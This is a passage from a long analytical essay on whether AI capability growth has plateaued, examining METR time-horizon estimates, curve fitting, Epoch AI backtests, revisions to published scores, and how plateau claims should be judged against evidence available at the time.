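| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error, but Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair. They chose that curve to minimise this error, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. They had fitted the two-part models to success and failure on individual tasks. They also measured every error on the same 15 AI models they used for fitting, which gave an advantage to curves with more adjustable constants. They say that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer title, which includes the claim that AI capabilities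 "are not increasing exponentially". Its abstract keeps the disclaimer about forecasting and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Minutes or logarithms

The June 2025 inflection depends heavily on fitting minutes instead of their logarithms. GPT-2's horizon was 2.4 seconds, according to *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original figures, and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. The table shows how much two mistakes would add to the total error that the fitting program minimises.

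| Mistake | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Curve is twice too high for GPT-2 | 0.0016 | 0.48 |
| Curve is 10% too high for GPT-5 | 188 | 0.009 |

When a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds over 100,000 times as much squared error as missing GPT-2's by a factor of two. When the curve is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, the GPT-2 miss adds about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 miss. A curve that gave GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 a horizon of five minutes each would be wrong by a factor of more than 100 for GPT-2, but the three errors together would raise the mean squared error over 15 models by less than 5 square minutes. A fit in minutes therefore makes almost no use of the years before GPT-4. It depends mostly on the handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, over which an S-curve and an exponential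 are hard to tell apart.

Least squares weights estimates sensibly when their errors are of similar size. METR's uncertainty in minutes grows with the horizon, from a few minutes either way for GPT-4 to hours for the newest models, while its uncertainty in the logarithm of the horizon is roughly constant. It is therefore more reasonable to fit the logarithms than the minutes.

Whether the curve has an inflection also depends on the scale. The logarithm of a logistic curve gets steadily less steep from the beginning, so it has no inflection. A claim that the inflection has passed is therefore about minutes of human work, and extending it to ability would need a separate argument.

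### The models that came next

The paper does not state the ceiling of its single S-curve, but the numbers it does give set an upper limit. With 15 models and a mean squared error of 27.37, the squared errors add up to about 411, so no single error can exceed 20 minutes. The curve was therefore at 157 minutes or less when OpenAI released GPT-5, two months after the inflection. It was lower still at the inflection, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height there, so the ceiling was below five and a quarter hours. If the curve passed close to GPT-5's actual horizon, the ceiling was below about four and a half hours, roughly twice the level at the time, as Sandberg and colleagues would have predicted.

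The 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the newest of them. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, already near or above the ceiling, although with a very wide interval. METR included Opus 4.5 in its January edition, a week before the paper appeared. Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview in spring at 16 hours or more.

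METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the later values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the highest possible ceiling by 55% gives about eight hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) includes that value, but METR's lower bound for Mythos is twice as high, so the single S-curve was wrong within months.

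Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people saw too early. That criticism is fair to the paper's single curve but not to its two-part model, which gave nearly the same forecast as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only models released after that date can test it. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months, as in METR's original trend, gives a forecast of 8 to 13 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, depending on the edition of the tasks. The two-part model would have given a somewhat lower forecast. The reported figure of a working week is several times higher than either, though it is second-hand and comes from another new set of tasks.

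### Four curves that fit equally well

The failure of one S-curve does not show that growth is exponential. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that Nguyen and Fithian cite as Moss (2026), compares four shapes for the growth of models' ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. It estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, with difficulty rising in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. A straight line in ability therefore means that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human hours, grows exponentially.

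All four shapes fit METR's results about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives the average predicted dates when a model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month and at tasks that take a person 125 years.

| Shape of ability over time | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
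| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The scoring method helps explain the equal fit. The analysis left out one result at a time and predicted it from all the others, so the program could usually rely on results from both older and newer models. Any smooth curve through the data can fill such gaps, but doing so is little evidence that it will predict the next two years. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the data barely changed the initial guess of that date.

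A power law can bend either way, and the best fit bent upwards, so the data did not favour growth slower than exponential. This counts against the claim that growth was already slowing. It is weaker evidence against a future plateau, because slight acceleration is consistent with both ever faster growth and the lower half of an S-curve.

METR's Thomas Kwa objected that the analysis included only recent models. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole record since 2019. Moss then added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none of them matched a kink in the record around mid-2024.

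The forecasts are also less certain than their stated ranges suggest, because the analysis treats human completion times as exactly known. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks. METR estimated the times for the rest. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The data are therefore least reliable for the longest tasks, which are the ones that would show a plateau among the best models.

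Choosing a stricter success rate doesn't resolve the disagreement. Moss puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes, because tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate. Barry built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. But in Moss's analysis, accounting for the variation in difficulty delays the predicted dates by 10 to 20 months for every curve shape, and the shapes remain as hard to tell apart as before.

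Readers can also see different trends in the 50% and 80% horizons. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter said the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly with reasoning models and returned to its earlier, slower pace after o3. The author replied that the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown of that kind and preferred to wait for a few more models.

### Testing curves on later data

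A better test is to hide the most recent data, fit each curve to the rest and see which predicts the hidden part best. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight kinds of curve and four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date in 2024 or early 2025, predicted what came later, then added one more observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

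On the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, accelerating curves made better predictions than a single straight line through all the data since 2023. A pair of lines described the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. The conclusions held when Epoch selected the models in other ways, such as by counting only the main numbered releases of the three largest developers.

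A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, so they showed no acceleration. Models on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike in the tasks that developers have concentrated on in reinforcement learning. That would support the suspicion that acceleration is strongest where tests resemble training. But the WeirdML record covers only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so it may be too short to show a change in the trend.

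The pair of lines benefits from hindsight, since someone predicting in mid-2024 could not have known that reasoning models were coming. Its success shows that it describes the change well, but not that anyone could have foreseen the change or could foresee the next one.

For plateau claims, the choice of curves matters even more. This is what each of the eight can do, with t for time and the other letters for constants:

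| Curve | Formula | Can it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | two straight lines | Only if reasoning models improve more slowly |
| Broken line | straight, with at most one break | Yes, at the break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t), c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | No |
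| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct), c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | No |

Epoch restricted the constants of the smooth curves so that none can flatten while rising. Only the broken line and the separate lines could show a slowdown, and both would probably have missed a recent one. The broken line allows at most one break, which would fall at the 2024 acceleration. The separate lines allow the pace to change when reasoning models arrived, but not again among those models. If progress had sped up in 2024 and slowed in early 2026, the test would have detected the speed-up and averaged the slowdown into the slope that followed.

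This means the study can't count as evidence that no slowdown had begun by April 2026. Its finding of an acceleration is unaffected, because a straight line was also tested and did worse on three of the four measures. A fairer test for a slowdown would add an S-curve and a line with two breaks, and judge them the same way, by their errors on later data.

### Betting on the age of a trend

If fitted curves can't settle the question, one could ask how long trends usually last. Astral Codex Ten argues that someone who knows nothing about a process should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted (Lindy's law). The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives an estimate of seven more years. It puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

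The figure follows from a single assumption: that we are looking at the trend at a random moment of its life. Let A be its age so far and T its total lifetime. The fraction A/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than s further years if T is greater than A + s, which means that A/T is less than A/(A + s). So

P(more than s further years) = A / (A + s)

With A = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of an end within two years is 22%. Setting s equal to A gives 1/2, so the median is seven more years. The essay also calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because very long lifetimes remain too likely.

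The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The essay itself says that the prediction should depend on the time since the trend last changed shape. By Epoch's analysis, the ECI last changed slope in April 2024, when it accelerated. Counted from there, the trend was about two years old when the essay appeared, and the chance of another change within two years was about half. The rule doesn't predict whether that change would be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

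The assumption that people observe the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. It is natural in the essay's example of a geyser that someone happens to walk past, but people examine AI trends when spending is at a record or a new model has disappointed them. Either may be related to how close the trend is to its end. Sandberg and colleagues accept a closely related rule, by the physicist J. Richard Gott, for estimating the date of an inflection when the start of the process is known, but they warn that it has drawn serious criticism.

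Astral Codex Ten recommends the rule only to those who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress, and says that understanding the process is the best way to predict it. Most people know something about that process, such as roughly how fast companies can build data centres and that spending can't multiply every year for long. This knowledge could justify a higher or lower number than 22%, but anyone proposing one would have to argue for it from those inputs.

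The essay's historical examples are weaker support than they seem. It describes forecasters who wrongly predicted, year after year, that birth rates would stop falling or that solar installations would level off. These cases were chosen because the predictions failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. The essay also includes a chart of airspeed records, which did level off.

Even if we take the rule at face value, its formula puts the probability that the trend ends within five years at 5/12, or 42%. That is a good reason not to be sure that the trend is about to end, or that it will continue.

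### How long a stop takes to show

If progress stopped completely tomorrow, the data might not show it for months. GPT-5's interval of 117 to 480 minutes covers a factor of 4.1, or about two doublings, which is eight months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Two models released half a year apart could therefore have quite different abilities and still have widely overlapping intervals.

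We can make this more exact by comparing the last model before the stop with a new record candidate some months later. Assume that the old growth rate is known, that the two estimates have independent errors of equal size, and that an analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction. For an 80% chance of noticing the shortfall, it must be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference:

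months needed = 2.8 · √2 · (standard error of one estimate) / (progress lost per month)

GPT-5's interval implies a standard error of 0.52 doublings. The ECI is rising 15 points a year, and Epoch's 90% intervals for it are three to seven points wide, which implies standard errors of 0.9 to 2.1 points. The table gives the results for a complete stop and two slowdowns.

| Measure and assumed noise | Complete stop | Slowdown to a quarter of the pace | Slowdown to half the pace |
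|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 4-month doubling, error 0.52 doublings | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| Index, error 0.9 points | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Index, error 1.5 points | 5 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Index, error 2.1 points | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |

The index detects a stop sooner because it combines many benchmarks, although it still has their shared biases. If testing the two models on the same tasks makes their errors similar, the errors partly cancel and the wait is shorter. Running each model more often would not help much. METR (2026) typically makes eight attempts per task, but the attempts usually have the same result, so the number and variety of tasks limit precision more.

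Other complications make the wait longer. Some models are unusually good or bad for their release date, even when measured perfectly. If this scatter had a standard deviation of two points on the index, the wait to detect a complete stop in the third row would grow from five months to eight. The calculation also assumes that a new model and its score are available on the right day. METR warns on the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results may come some time after a release and that it may skip some models.

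Changes to the tasks can cause errors of a similar size. In its January edition, METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the model had not changed. That increase equals 0.63 doublings, or two and a half months of progress. METR also lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Together these revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Someone who compared a new model's score with an old edition's trend could therefore miss a slowdown, or find one that did not exist.

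Checking for a slowdown after every launch raises the risk of a false alarm. Under the assumptions above, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a slowdown even if progress never slows. Over ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false slowdown is 22%. An analyst who announces a plateau at the first disappointing score needs a stricter threshold than one who makes a single comparison on a date fixed in advance.

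Tracking success on tasks of a fixed length loses less information than tracking a fitted horizon. Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's estimated chance of success on tasks of set lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the model's release date. If the curves for 4-hour and 16-hour tasks both went flat well below 100%, that would be a clearer sign of a plateau than a flat horizon, whose value depends on a few tasks near the 50% mark. These curves still come from a statistical model, and there are few long tasks, so we would still have to wait to tell a plateau from continued growth.

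*METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time returned from 3.5 months to seven, the pace would halve, and by the same formula the change would take about 14 months to show in METR's data. If the slowdown began in the middle of 2026, we should not expect to see it clearly before the autumn of 2027.

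## How can one establish what AI could do on a past date?

An estimate of what AI could do on a past date depends on which models count, how the testers ran them, and whether one uses the scores published at the time or their later corrections. The choice of models alone changes METR's time horizon for spring 2026 by a third or more.

### One model, several dates

A model exists from the day its developer finishes training it, but outsiders may not be able to use it until months later, and independent test results may take longer still. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic released the model in April, and METR added it to its public chart on 8 May, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The longest horizon of any model on 15 April therefore has three answers:

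| Models that count | Longest 50% horizon on 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Those with a published METR estimate | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| All released models | at least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) |
| All models, released or not | at least 16 hours, possibly much more |

A careful outsider could have guessed the second answer in April. Donahue (2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*) related general capability scores to METR's time horizons for 19 models and predicted on 7 April that Mythos would have a horizon of about 16 hours. METR's later result fits this prediction, but it is only a lower bound, so it also fits a horizon of 30 hours.

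Such delays are normal. METR publishes an estimate only once the model is public and METR is confident in the number, and testing usually takes at least one to two weeks. Opus 4.6 appeared on the chart 15 days after its release, Opus 4.5 after 25 days, GPT-5.2 after 55 and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. On 1 February 2026, the chart still showed Opus 4.5 in the lead with 5 hours 20 minutes. Three days later, METR added GPT-5.2, with 6 hours 34 minutes. Because METR plots models by release date, the chart now shows GPT-5.2 taking the record on 11 December, although no reader could have learned this before February.

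Some releases never get an estimate from METR. In early September, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as missing, and METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A flat stretch on the chart may just mean that METR had not had time to test newer models.

Unreleased models are harder to date, because outsiders rarely learn when a company finished training them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes an exception, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The resulting risk assessment covered February and March, but METR published it on 19 May. The assessment found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgment.

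People who count the same models may still disagree about which was best. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model an ECI of 156 and ranks it second among the models available at its release, behind GPT-5.2 at 157. But on METR's chart, Opus 4.6 had almost twice GPT-5.2's time horizon.

### How two estimates changed in three months

The published values for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were revised several times between December 2025 and March 2026. Each column shows the values a reader would have found on that column's date.

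| 50% horizon | 19 December | 29 January | 20 February | 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 5 h 20 min | up to 20% lower |
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | about 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min |

The January change came from new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to the old set of 170, removed 15 and revised 53, many of them because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering the upper end of its 95% interval from about 21 hours to 12. In the December statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR had already said that it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours, and had attributed the high upper limit to a shortage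 of long tasks.

In March METR corrected a mistake. To fit the curve that relates a model's success to the length of the task, its program was supposed to find the values that made the observed results most likely. Instead, as METR explains, it had been maximising

C · Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)] − β²

Here S is the model's observed success rate on a task, p is the rate the curve predicts, and w is a weight that reduces the influence of groups of similar tasks. The sum measures how well the curve fits. The last term penalises a large β, the slope of the curve. With C set to 10, the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too flat. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

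A curve that is too flat overstates a strong model's horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. If each doubling of task length halves its odds of success (a slope of 0.69), its success rate falls to 50% at four hours. With a slope of 0.6, it falls to 50% at about five hours. For a weak model, the flatter curve understates the horizon. A model that completes 20% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 15 minutes with the steeper slope and 12 minutes with the flatter one. The mistake therefore made growth look slightly too fast, and it affected the doubling times that METR had published in January. If the newest model's horizon was 20% too high and the earliest was right, a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 should have been about 93.

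The first estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026). The corrected interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the revision was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already stated. But people usually repeat the central estimate without the interval, and they may compare estimates from different dates. Dividing February's 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 by December's figure for Opus 4.5 suggests that the horizon tripled in under three months. When both estimates use the same tasks and contain the same mistake, the increase is 2.7-fold.

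METR kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" after the March correction, so the label doesn't distinguish between its two figures for the same model, 14.5 and 12 hours. Cotra avoids this confusion in a post of 5 March, using footnotes to explain which tasks each number came from, when METR published it and what the correction changed.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 may not be final either. METR tried a version of its method in which all models share one slope. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the current method did, and it gives a little over eight hours for Opus 4.6. Adjusting the current method for errors in the human completion times gives about seven and a half hours, though METR considers that adjustment very uncertain. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

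### When a revision removes a plateau, or progress

Revising old scores can change whether they show a plateau. In December 2025, METR's 80% horizon was 27 minutes for GPT-5, 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for Opus 4.5. A participant in the discussion of the Opus 4.5 result called the recent 80% horizons "essentially flat", which was a fair reading of those numbers. On the new tasks, METR's first estimates for the same three models were 32, 41 and 42 minutes, so Opus 4.5's horizon was now almost a third longer than GPT-5's instead of equal to it. The March correction may have narrowed the difference again, since it generally raised 80% horizons and affected earlier models more.

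GPT-4's apparent improvement, by contrast, disappeared when METR changed its tasks. On the old tasks, METR had estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version and 8.5 minutes for the November version, a gain of 57% in eight months. On the new tasks, the estimates are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The intervals were wide in both editions, so the data never clearly showed that GPT-4 had improved, but anyone who relied on the central estimates would have seen progress in one edition and a plateau in the next.

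A later number is not necessarily more accurate. The March correction removed an error, so there is no reason to keep using the old values as measurements of ability. In the January revision, METR also changed what it was measuring. It adopted new tasks that it considers better overall, but it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. To compare two models, one should therefore use a single edition, even an old one if only that edition includes both.

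### Two scores on one day

The same model can get very different scores on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. With a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context, Astra scored 99.9%.

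Both scores are valid measures of what AI could do that day, since both harnesses already existed. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, because the 99.9% score reflects OpenAI's software as well as its model. To find out whether any AI could solve these games, one should use the 99.9% score. But the difference between that score and an earlier model's score with the standard harness can't be attributed entirely to better models.

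The decision is harder when the better harness comes later. Suppose a model scores 40% in January, and in June somebody builds a harness that raises the same model's score to 55%. Could AI score 55% in January?

One argument for counting the later score is that the model itself has not changed, so June's experiment revealed an ability it already had. This matters most for safety. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack once it has the right tools, it was already dangerous when its developer released it, and an evaluator who reported only the January score would have underestimated the risk.

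On the other hand, nobody could get 55% from the model in January, and the later harness may account for part of the score. Its designer may have studied the benchmark for months, split each task into easier steps or used a newer model to write the software. In the extreme case, a harness that contained the answers would give any model a perfect score. The telescope comparison fails here, because a harness can add to the result instead of only revealing what the model could already do.

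If the harness is general and people could have built it with the knowledge of the time, I would count the later result as evidence of what the model could have done then. Allowing more tokens is a clear example. A result from a harness tailored to the benchmark shows what the model and harness could do together in June, but is weak evidence of what was possible in January. Recording separate dates for the model and the harness lets readers apply their own rule.

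The rule also has to be the same for old and new models. Suppose a new model scores 60% in June with the better harness. That is 20 points above the old model's 40%, but 15 of those points came from the harness. Someone who says models have plateaued could be right, and someone who says AI systems have improved a great deal is also right.

### Why old models are hard to test again

It is often impossible to run every old model again with today's harness and tasks, though that would be the obvious solution. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer available, and others were too far from the frontier to be worth the effort. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required large changes to the software through which models use tools. METR's trend since 2019 therefore combines old estimates for these three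 with new estimates for later models. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with its old software, just before OpenAI withdrew both models.

Rerunning an old model with new software can also understate what it could do. When METR replaced its own testing system, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it tested five models with both on the old tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both models had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, and METR could not identify why. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, but the difference in its success rates was not significant. On the new tasks, three models got very similar results with both systems, so the effect on the published trend was probably small.

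A model may also change while its name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The first version of their paper reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%. But every number in that test was prime, so a switch from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would by itself have produced the same fall. A later version, which added numbers that are not prime, reported a fall from 84% to 51%.

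That study is strong evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but weaker evidence that it had become less able. The change in behaviour is enough to make past results hard to interpret. A score for "GPT-4" without a date or version can't be matched to a particular model, and a test run now under an old name may measure a different version. Developers reduce the problem when they give each version a fixed label and keep it available. Downloadable models avoid both retirement and silent changes, but the company hosting them can still affect the results, and METR has to find a host that runs them correctly before testing them.

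Finally, a test may have leaked into training data since the old model took it. A newer model may then have seen the answers during training, which can skew the comparison. The leak doesn't affect an old model whose weights are unchanged, unless it can browse the web and find solutions published since. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public, and developers are asked not to train on them. According to METR, excluding those 34 lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by no more than 5% to 10%.

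METR doubts that contamination caused this difference, although it looks that way. Almost all of the difference comes from five machine-learning research tasks that METR took from another benchmark, RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks. A few tasks that happen to suit one model can change its estimate by 40% even if nobody has cheated.

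### Data vintages

Economists faced the same problem with official statistics. A government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output within weeks and then revises it, sometimes for years, so an economist who tests an old forecast against today's figures is using information that the forecaster never had. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (2001), Dean Croushore and Tom Stark collected the figures as they had stood at regular past dates and called each snapshot a vintage.

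Their dataset has a row for each quarter the statistics describe and a column for each vintage. A column shows the whole official series as it stood on one date, and a row shows how the estimate for one quarter changed. The table of METR's estimates for the two Opus models has the same structure, with models in place of quarters.

Nobody seems to maintain a complete dataset of this kind for AI, but some of the material for one exists. METR has published the data behind both editions of its tasks, and its website has a dated log of additions and corrections. Preprint servers keep dated versions of papers, so one can still find the original prime-number result. Web archives hold copies of leaderboards. Scores at launch appear in system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, and in reports by outside evaluators.

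These sources need some care. An archived leaderboard shows the scores posted when the page was archived, but the tests may have been run weeks earlier. System cards usually report scores from the developer's own harness. Outside evaluators may need the developer's approval to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams, for example, had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's estimates of that model's time horizon have also changed: the report gave 2 hours 42 minutes, METR's January table gives 2 hours 53 minutes on the old tasks, and METR's first estimate on the new tasks was 3 hours 57 minutes.

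With dated sources, one can put the original answer next to the current one:

| Question | Known then | Known now |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% horizon of a released model at the end of 2025 | 4 h 49 min (Opus 4.5) | up to 6 h 34 min (GPT-5.2) |
| Best ARC-AGI-3 score at its launch in March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 0.50% (Opus 4.6) |
| ECI of o1, released in December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
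| GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 35% | 72.5% on the corrected problems |

The first row changed because METR published a result late, and the figure for GPT-5.2 is a maximum because it predates the March correction. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from the March and April versions of ARC Prize's paper. The record holder changed over a difference of 0.13 points, which means almost nothing on a test where both models failed nearly everything. The ECI moves a little in each edition because Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together, so a new score for one model can shift the others. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 154.0 in one edition and 153 on Epoch AI's page for Opus 4.6. Shifts that small can't create or hide a year-long plateau, but they are as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, so they can change which model ranks first on a given date.

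The right column is the better guide to what AI could do, as long as the revision corrected errors or added missing models. Only the left column is relevant to what a speaker could have known, and even it may overstate that knowledge if the result appeared a few days after the speech.

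## How should a claim be judged by the evidence of its own time?

A claim that AI had plateaued by some date should be judged on three separate questions: whether it was true at that date on the best evidence we have now, whether the evidence available then supported it, and whether the plateau continued as the speaker implied. The answers can differ, because a speaker can reason well from misleading data, or reason badly and be right by luck. People often merge the three into a single verdict of right or wrong, usually based on what happened next because that is easiest to look up.

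### Three verdicts

Suppose someone says on 1 March that AI has plateaued. We agree to define a plateau as the best score on an index rising by less than 3.75 points a year, a quarter of its earlier pace of 15. The claim is true if today's corrected data show a plateau over an agreed period before 1 March. It is borne out if there was also a plateau over an agreed period afterwards, say a year. It is supported if someone who knew only what was public on 1 March had good reason to believe it.

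These invented cases cover all eight combinations:

| What happened | True? | Supported? | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on several sound tests had been flat for a year and stayed flat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on several sound tests had been flat for a year, but a new training method raised them in April | Yes | Yes | No |
| The speaker cited only a saturated test, but later results from a harder test show that progress had stopped, and it did not resume | Yes | No | Yes |
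| The speaker cited only a saturated test; progress had in fact stopped, but it resumed in April | Yes | No | No |
| A faulty grading program hid a steady rise until March, when funding collapsed and progress stopped | No | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty grading program hid a steady rise, which continued | No | Yes | No |
| Scores were rising and the speaker merely disliked a new chatbot, but funding collapsed a week later | No | No | Yes |
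| Scores were rising, the speaker merely disliked a new chatbot, and scores kept rising | No | No | No |

Someone who said AI had plateaued based on a complaint about a chatbot, just before funding collapsed, will probably get more credit than someone who said so based on sound tests, just before a breakthrough. But the complaint was a poor reason to expect a plateau. A historian of AI wants to know whether the claim was true, while a reader deciding whether to trust the same speaker again should care more about whether the evidence at the time supported it.

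### A pause and a peak look the same

Someone who says "AI has plateaued" usually means more than a fact about the past, such as "The record has not risen since September." They also imply that the flat stretch is not just a pause before the next rise, and whether that is true depends on events that have not happened yet.

The philosopher Arthur Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes an event by referring to later events. *What did Danto show?* explains the idea through his imaginary Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens as it happens and records it. In 1618 the Chronicler could have recorded the revolt in Prague, but not that it began the Thirty Years War, because nobody could know how long the war would last. Similarly, biologists can call a split in an animal population the origin of a new species only many generations later, if the two groups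 have become different enough.

The essay adds that people can also miss what an event shows because they lack a concept. Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils in 1831 and did not notice the scratched rocks and moraines that glaciers had left around him. Similarly, nobody in 2023 could have said that GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes, because METR introduced that measure in 2025. It is reasonable to blame a speaker for ignoring published results, but not for failing to use a measure that did not exist.

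*What did Danto show?* concludes that all this has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some questions have to wait. For plateau claims, it has at least one use: separating what more testing could have settled from what it could not. More tests on 1 March might have shown whether scores had really been flat, but not whether they would stay flat, unless someone had tested the models that developers had finished but not released. Because companies already have some of the models they will release later, a perfectly informed observer could often have predicted the next record.

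### How economists date recessions

Economists have the same difficulty with recessions. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides in which months the economy peaked and reached its low point. It announces a peak only when it is confident that a recession has occurred. By then, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, even an immediate recovery would count as a new expansion, not a continuation of the old one.

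NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the delays since 1980 in dating the economy's peaks and low points. They ran from 4 to 12 months for the six peaks, averaging about 7, and from 8 to 21 months for the six low points, averaging about 15. By waiting, the committee has avoided having to change any date since it was founded in 1978. Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) says the delay occurs because statistics take time to compile and a change of trend takes time to discern. Both reasons also apply to benchmark scores.

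The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that the economy had peaked in December 2007. An economist who said in June 2008 that the country was in recession was right, and may have had good evidence, even though the committee hadn't confirmed it yet. Likewise, the evidence behind a plateau claim has to justify the confidence the speaker expressed, even if it doesn't meet the committee's standard of waiting until there is no doubt.

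Confirmation can also come after the event is over. In June 2020 the committee announced that the economy had peaked in February, but it later decided that the recession had ended in April. A real plateau could likewise end before anyone has enough data to confirm it.

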